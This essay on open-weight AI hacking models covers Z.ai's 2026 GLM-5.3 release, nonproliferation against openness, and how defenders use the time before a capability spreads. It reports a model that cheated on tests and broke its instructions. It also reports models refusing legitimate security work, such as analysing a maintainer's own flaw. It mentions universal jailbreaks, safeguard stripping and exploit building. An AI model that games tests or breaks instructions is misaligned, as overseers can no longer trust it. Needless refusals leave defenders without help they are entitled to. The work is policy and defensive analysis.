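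At best, these methods make it harder to restore an ability. They can't recall a model once it is released, and they don't affect older weights that people have already downloaded. AISI judges that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. The leading open-weight models of 2026 had few safeguards to remove. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

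Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around safeguards on almost any subject, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for every user at once.

### Two weeks in August

Z.ai combined several of these restrictions when it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. It wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during training. The company planned to publish the weights in about two weeks, after safety tests and work on the safeguards. Until then it would give access to selected partners, and it planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

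Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders as well. It published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026) and offered to check the code of selected projects. Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

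The weights appeared on August 28. Z.ai's licence lets people use, modify and sell the model but, unusually, requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before offering it as a service. This condition covers the largest cloud companies but not smaller hosts, and criminals can ignore it.

The delay varied within the model family. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, on August 27 without the licence condition, and people had already been using it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. The French site Le Fil IA (2026), in a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic got the Flash version to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Epoch AI's attempts on Chrome cost far more and failed, so Anthropic's test probably gave the model an easier starting point.

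Two weeks of restricted access could help most by giving software developers time to fix the flaws that the model had found. But security researchers usually give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Projects that could respond quickly gained something, but volunteers with nine new reports to deal with, the average on Z.ai's list, may well not have finished.

Z.ai could also use the time to improve the safeguards, but this made little difference for the published weights. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. By the end of September, according to Le Fil IA, people were already circulating versions without restrictions. Limiting sensitive functions to trusted users also did little once anyone could download the whole model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able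 to control how people changed or used the model.

The tests could have led Z.ai to cancel the release, which would have been the strongest reason to run them. It is hard to know how seriously Z.ai considered cancelling. The company announced a release date before the tests were finished, and the safeguards it eventually judged good enough were weak.

Finally, Z.ai's delay set an example. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified a delayed release publicly on safety grounds. In October Moonshot also briefly held back its weights and said it had reduced its model's hacking ability. Z.ai's example may have contributed to that decision, though Moonshot could have done the same without it.

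Counting from April 7, the delay extended the wait for an open-weight model of this kind from 129 days to 143, an 11% increase. It had almost no downside for Z.ai and was worth doing, but two weeks can't make up for months in which a software project didn't prepare. The released model was close to the one Anthropic had restricted. The Donweb blog post *GLM-5.3* reports that it built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

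### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes far longer restrictions, to deny terrorists access indefinitely to AI that could cause a catastrophe. Toner summarises the programme as three parts. Compute security means tracking advanced chips and restricting their spread. Information security means securing the weights of models that people could misuse. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

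Safeguards, weight security and chip restrictions support each other. A model's safeguards won't stop a thief who can take its weights and strip the safeguards out. Guarding the weights helps less if many other groups have the chips to train an equivalent model. Chips are practical to restrict because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments already restrict fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and few people think they should stop because the restrictions are imperfect.

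The strongest argument for the programme is the size of the possible harm. In Righetti's main scenario, AI raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. If such an epidemic killed 10 million people, each year that governments kept the capability from spreading would save 85,000 lives on average, and even a two-week delay would save about 3,300. The death toll is an assumption and Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, but even a tenth of that benefit would justify considerable expense.

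Toner accepts most of the premises: that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that society isn't ready, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She objects to the conclusion because keeping a given level of capability from spreading takes more effort each year.

A training run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days. The next table gives rough estimates of how many H100s it would take in later years to reproduce the same capability in 100 days, if the computing needed falls twofold each year (the low end of Ho's range) or tenfold (Ho's best guess).

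| Years after the first run | Chips needed if computing halves each year | Chips needed if it falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 7,250 | 290 |
| 3 | 3,625 | 29 |
| 4 | 1,813 | 3 |

At first a government only has to watch the owners of large data centres. In the faster case, it also has to watch university departments and small companies by the third year, and hobbyists by the fourth. Even fewer chips would be needed if they were newer. If somebody publishes the weights, the government also has to watch everyone with enough hardware to run them. Toner concludes that a regime that seriously tried this would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She adds that some people in the AI safety movement have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer.

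Advocates can reply that control stays feasible for many years in the table's slower case, and that the rate is very uncertain. They can also say that restrictions may only need to last a short time, because AI will soon change the world so much that today's plans for later years are irrelevant. Toner has often heard this second reply when she presses people who call for nonproliferation. Many of them want a delay of a year or two before open releases, protection against Chinese theft of American models, and time for defenders to adapt. She thinks this is close to her own view, and that they would be more persuasive if they said plainly that this is what they want.

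Toner and the advocates of nonproliferation agree on much. She is open to some use of all three parts of the programme, and she supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a particular capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building security features into chips, which Toner finds promising for verifying an agreement between the United States and China, but not for stopping terrorists. They disagree mainly over whether governments should try to keep a capability from the public permanently.

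For hacking, the events of 2026 support Toner's view. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, guarded its weights and banned distillers, and the United States limited China's chips, yet a comparable model was public in under five months. These measures tested only part of the nonproliferation programme, because nobody was tracking individual chips and no rule stopped Z.ai from publishing. But a full programme would need China's cooperation, and the Chinese government has backed open weights.

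The case for longer restrictions is stronger in biology because one successful attack could do far more harm, vaccines take much longer than software updates, and filtering the training data seems to work. Toner's objection about cost applies there too, but a delay of even a few years could help a lot. She admits that her preferred approach could fail if AI advances very fast, or if new techniques suddenly make models already public much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to showing the second with GLM-5.3, when it more than doubled the exploit-writing scores of a base model whose weights had been public since June.

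### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights ask how much a release adds to the danger that already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this the marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
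4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and older tools such as search engines.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps, so the evidence did not show how much risk open models added.

This approach is useful for GLM-5.3 because it draws attention to what an attacker could do without the model. KIberblick argues that the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines suggest. Even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone with the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. The important change is that no provider can ban someone who runs the model privately. That matters most to attackers whom providers would otherwise catch, and Anthropic's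 record of banned accounts suggests there are many of them.

Marginal risk can mislead when releases follow each other quickly. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in June, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in August. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already public, every release seems to add only limited risk, even though the top score among these models more than doubled in two months. Comparing each model with what was available a year earlier would avoid this problem.

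Open models also help defenders when a closed model's safeguards would hinder their work, which is why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. KIberblick describes an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own software. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point, since large technology companies can probably use a new model as fast as criminals can, while hospitals and utilities will be slower however open the model is.

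Another argument against managed access is that it lets a few American companies decide whose software gets protected first, while they also sell the protection. Z.ai makes a similar case and has a commercial interest of its own, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. A foreign government may also hesitate to rely on a model that an American company or the American government could withdraw. OpenAI has proposed extending its programme to allied democracies over time, which would help some countries but leave out many others.

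Restriction also makes a developer's claims hard to check. Anthropic had an interest in describing Mythos Preview as a breakthrough, and few outsiders could test it. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests, but most people could not check that either. Government testers such as AISI help, but the public has to trust their unpublished tests. Any competent group can repeat tests of an open-weight model. Irregular, for example, tested GLM-5.3 in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions.

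Open release has real benefits, but most of them don't require releasing a model immediately. Researchers can check a model's abilities just as well six months later, and defenders can get early access through a broad vetting programme. A permanent restriction would sacrifice much more, so the case for openness is stronger against indefinite restriction than against a delay with an end date.

### Where governments stand

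The American government has so far concentrated on closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, and The Next Web reports that it does not appear to cover open-weight models. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because their publication cannot be undone. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over Z.ai or Moonshot anyway. In August, Axios wrote that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

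Congress has focused on American users of Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report that calls American companies' use of these models a security risk. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. This could reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it would not stop criminals from getting GLM-5.3. More capable American open models could also give attackers another source of AI capabilities.

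China may gain more direct control over releases. On October 16 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption would presumably cover the published weights of GLM-5.3. A new model might need a license, which could let Beijing delay a release it considered dangerous.

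The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims but expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. Graham Webster of Stanford made a similar point in The Next Web about China's existing rules, which he thinks deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

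## Using the time before a capability is everywhere

Restrictions have so far kept exploit-writing models from the public for months rather than years, so what defenders do in those months matters a lot. Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but most attackers can't do it yet. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders.

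### Two durations

Let L be the time until attackers have a capability, and D the time defenders need to make it much less harmful. Both start on the day somebody first demonstrates the capability. If D is longer than L, defenders face a period of exposure:

exposure = D − L

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published evidence that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reported. If open-weight models trail by the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for hacking, attackers would get an equivalent one between October 7 and November 7. The table compares those dates with August 28, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The table's times for defenders are illustrative.

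| Defender | Time needed | Exposure if attackers have the model on October 7 | On November 7 | On August 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker with early access and automatic updates | 3 months | None | None | None |
| Company that tests every update before installing it | 6 months | None | None | 1.3 months |
| The same company, starting three months late | 9 months | 3 months | 2 months | 4.3 months |
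| Hospital with machines that are hard to update | 18 months | 12 months | 11 months | 13.3 months |

GLM-5.3 arrived 40 days before the earliest forecast date. The buffer arguably lasted longer, because GLM-5.3 ranks slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. But it probably ended by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a newer Anthropic model at attacking test networks.

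If a defender will finish after the model's release anyway, delaying the release by a month shortens their exposure as much as finishing a month sooner would. A delay also helps every late defender at once. But a two-week delay like Z.ai's doesn't help the hospital much, because it removes only two weeks from more than a year of exposure.

The example assumes that attackers have nothing comparable until the weights appear, but a few outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day, and some states may have similar tools. It also assumes that attackers use the model immediately, which overstates the danger. Finally, it assumes that defenders finish on a particular day, when real defences improve gradually and each stronger model can find flaws the last one missed.

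Besides limited delays, Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting capabilities better, so that defenders start before anyone has demonstrated them. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's agencies for ambitious defence and health research, which funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

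### Avoiding, defending and remedying

What defenders should do with the time is the subject of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a capability without changing the capability itself or who has it. They divide the possible measures into three groups, according to where each one interrupts the path from a model to its effects:

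- avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive;
- defence makes it less likely that the use causes its first harm;
- remedy limits the damage that follows.

They apply all three to their example of the criminal who phishes an arms manufacturer and sells its designs to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government could make punishment more likely. To defend against it, the company could train staff to recognise phishing emails, install software that warns about them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway, remedies can reduce what the foreign state gains. If the company has stored false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't trust the designs. Governments could also give engineers reasons not to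 work for that state, because designs are often of limited use without someone who knows how to build from them.

The effects of the measures multiply, so if each of the three groups halves the expected harm, an eighth of it remains. No single measure has to work very well, which helps when there are only a few months to prepare.

Bernardi and colleagues list several measures against a terrorist attack on a power grid: international agreements on prosecuting the attackers, AI tools that detect and repair vulnerabilities, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid. The drills and backup power would be equally useful after a storm.

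Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call this capacity resilience. Knowing about a danger is often not enough. It took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood, partly because a response needs institutions with the money, skills and authority to act.

### Defences that work on everyone

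Repairing a browser flaw stops a student, a gang, a spy agency or a runaway AI agent from exploiting it. Whoever installs the repair doesn't need to know who would have attacked, which matters because the first misuser is hard to predict.

In the earlier worked example, the expected number of successful attacks a year was 0.1 by states, 0.2 by criminal groups and 0.1 by individuals. If a government stopped all attacks by criminal groups, the group most likely to succeed first, the total would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Halving every attacker's chance of success would have the same effect. But if individuals were ten times as inclined to attack as the government thought, the true total before either measure would be 1.3 a year. Stopping the criminal groups would then remove only 15% of that, while halving every attacker's chance of success would still remove half.

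Few defences reduce every attacker's chances equally. A state that finds one flaw repaired has the resources to look for another, and a patient attacker can write an email that no warning tool catches. Punishment depends on identifying the attacker, so it also works much better on some actors than on others. Still, a defence that mainly stops weaker attackers is valuable when a capability has just reached millions of them.

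### Hundreds of repairs

Firefox provides the best evidence that defenders can use a head start. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Ordinary browsing could have triggered 180 of them. Across all its releases in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the flaws it has described were 15 or 20 years old.

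Mozilla prepared before Mythos Preview was available. After Anthropic sent it a first set of flaws in February, Mozilla built a system in which AI agents searched individual files for flaws and wrote tests to confirm them. When the new model arrived, Mozilla only had to swap it in. Checking the flaws, repairing them and releasing the fixes was slower and took over 100 people.

Older defences also worked against Mythos Preview. Researchers had found several ways out of the sandbox, the part of the browser that confines a web page, by tampering with the same kind of internal object. Mozilla had responded by making those objects impossible to change instead of repairing each flaw. Logs later showed that Mythos Preview tried this way out many times and failed. A change that blocks a whole type of attack can therefore stay useful against models developed later.

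The number of repairs doesn't show how many flaws are left. In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in new code, but it would be surprising if all were. Firefox is probably much safer than it was in March against a model like Mythos Preview, but not necessarily against a better one.

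### A repair is also a clue

When a developer publishes a repair, anyone can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong. Users are vulnerable until they receive the repair, and this period is known as the patch gap. Most cyberattacks use already public flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Attackers often used to need weeks or months to turn a patch into an exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2020, the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws that were exploited after being patched, and 16 of them took attackers a month or more. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic measured how much AI has shortened this time. It gave the model Mythos Preview 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel,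 and the model built eight working exploits from each set.

| Test | Attacker's side | Defender's side |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's script engine, Mythos Preview | First exploit in just under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours | Median of 19 days from published repair to release |
| Core of Windows, Mythos Preview | Eight exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, at about $2,000 each | About 7 days to offer an update to 90% of a company's managed devices, and a forced restart on day 11 |
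| Complete Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 | Fastest attack in 12 hours, with a limit of 48 | Weekly releases by October |

The first test covered only the script engine, so an attacker would have needed further exploits to break out of the browser. GLM-5.3's attacks on the complete browser are more worrying. They succeeded against all six releases that Ament and colleagues tried, at about $1,000 each, and the model produced a page that could read a visitor's files without the visitor clicking anything. Mozilla had already moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates by then, which shortened the patch gap considerably, but the gap was still too long.

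Each repair gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, so after a month with 423 repairs, anyone slow to update is temporarily in more danger than before. Stopping repairs would still be worse, because a capable model can find many flaws without such clues.

### Finding is faster than installing

A company can search thousands of files for flaws at once, and a computer can confirm most of the results. Repairs are harder to speed up, because people have to decide which reports matter and then test, release and install each change. Axios explains that IT departments often test updates before installing them because a bad one can crash their systems, and that many updates require downtime.

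The repair for a single software flaw may have to be installed on millions of machines. The programmer who blogs as jyn argues that installation is now the main obstacle. Some critical systems need a technician on site or an update in carefully planned stages. Others are too old to benefit, since a repaired version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Anthropic says medical devices and industrial control systems are also slow or difficult to update.

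Developers also used to assume that they had plenty of time before anyone else found the same flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the usual 90 days for a repair no longer make sense, because the first person to report a flaw is less likely to be the only one who knows about it. Two people who use similar models to search the same code may well find the same flaw.

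There are several ways to shorten the gap:

- Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. This is harder for open-source projects, whose code is public, and secrecy ends once attackers can examine the finished program.
- Anthropic recommends moving important software to programming languages that rule out whole types of memory error, which would reduce the number of flaws to repair. Rewriting old software takes years, however.
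- Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI agents to repair the products they run without waiting for the seller. They would still need to test the repairs, and a hospital might reasonably hesitate to alter a certified medical device.

The Firefox evidence suggests that whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on how quickly fixes reach a system, though Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side it favours overall. Well-funded software that updates itself can probably get safer over time, since its maker can run the same searches as attackers and protect every user with one release. Systems that take months to update are likely to become less safe, at least until somebody replaces or isolates them.

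### Biology needs longer

The biological buffer may have started in May 2025, with Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models trail in biology, but if the lag were the same as in hacking, the buffer would have ended around the end of 2025. There may be more time left, because laboratory materials are an obstacle, as Adler pointed out, and the novices did poorly in laboratory trials. But biological defences also need much more time.

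Screening of DNA orders has developed slowly. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically, and private groups developed voluntary screening software a few years later, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The American government then took about two decades to adopt a rule with independent checks and penalties.

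NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes that rule, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with NIST-verified software, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The machines must block any job that verified software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

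The rule doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. This is a serious gap, because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway to keep the federal ones, but nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting by the journal Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but questions whether NIST will get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rule applies only in the United States and doesn't reach benchtop machines that laboratories already own.

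A law could cover every buyer. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published in June, called for mandatory screening. A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, and auditors would test suppliers with simulated attacks (summarised in AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). Both chambers of Congress had bipartisan bills in mid-November, but neither had become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty.

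The next table shows how long some biological defences take. The vaccine figures come from COVID-19, for which scientists developed vaccines faster than for any earlier disease.

| Defence | Counted from | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Verified screening for federally funded American buyers | The executive order of May 2025 | 29 months, to October 2027 |
| Screening by more than 80% of suppliers | A strategy published in June 2026 | Over three years, with a target of 2030 |
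| First authorised vaccine | Publication of the virus's genome | About 11 months |
| A first dose for half the world | Publication of the virus's genome | About 22 months |

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set the target for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if open-weight models trailed by two years in biology, they would match Claude Opus 4 in May 2027, five months before the American screening rule takes full effect.

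Vaccine makers can't start on a vaccine until they know the pathogen, but the buffer is still useful for shortening the wait that follows. Toner, who is not a specialist, offers a rough sketch that suggests investing in vaccines and antiviral drugs that each work against many viruses, and in factories that can quickly increase production.

A good mask works against almost any airborne germ, including one nobody has seen before, but governments have to buy protective equipment before an outbreak. In March 2020, American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that a full pandemic would require.

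Early detection makes every later measure easier. If infections double every three days, an outbreak that officials notice three weeks sooner is 128 times smaller when they start to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judges the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), uses COVID-19 as a stress test of disease monitoring and treats detection and response as seriously as prevention. Most investments in detection and response would also help in a natural pandemic, so their value doesn't depend on being right about AI. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, because DNA screening is only one of many defences.

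### When the buffer is too short

An incomplete defence still helps, even if a buffer is too short to finish the work, as Toner accepts it may be. Some defences take years, and the hacking buffer lasted about five months, so a critic could call planning around buffers wishful thinking. But a hospital that can't replace its old machines in five months may be able to disconnect some of them from the internet and test its backups, which would make an attack less harmful. If five months is too short to prepare, that is a reason to start earlier, because giving up on preparation would prolong the exposure.

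Several threats may also arrive together. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every four months, each takes six months to spread, and defenders deal with them one at a time, taking six months for each. They finish the first just in time, but are two months late for the second, four for the third and six for the fourth. The delays keep growing even though each buffer is still six months. Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances," about a worse case in which several new kinds of misuse arrive alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil within a few years.

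More staff would let defenders work on several threats at once, and some preparations help against many of them. Tested backups limit the damage from any attack that destroys data, and masks slow the spread of any airborne disease. These measures are worth starting early because they don't require a precise forecast. Fixes for specific flaws will still pile up if people can't install them as fast as models improve. By early September 2026, jyn expected an open-weight model as good as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within a year. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, almost twice GLM-5.3's score.

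In some fields, attackers may keep the advantage however long defenders have to prepare. A single release of a contagious pathogen could start an epidemic, while a vaccination campaign has to reach billions of people. This strengthens the case for longer restrictions in biology and for measures that limit the damage. In hacking, defenders who can't repair every flaw before attackers exploit it can at least divide a network into separate parts so that one break-in doesn't expose everything.

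Restricting access can also slow the defenders it is meant to help. Suppose that keeping a model from the public delays attackers by two months, but a small software company takes three months longer to secure its code without it. If the company was already going to finish after attackers were ready, it is exposed for an extra month. jyn argues that a blanket ban on the best models would take away defenders' most powerful tool when they need it most, and prefers access for approved organisations and individuals. Open-weight models built for defence can also help people without approved access. The Next Web mentions Antares, a family of such models from Cisco that searches code for vulnerabilities, although attackers can use them too.

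Access alone won't get flaws fixed. jyn thinks scanning for them is now cheap enough to need little public support, and that governments should pay for security engineers and require organisations to meet a deadline for fixing what they find. Local governments and hospitals would receive this funding first, since they are unlikely to get the money elsewhere.
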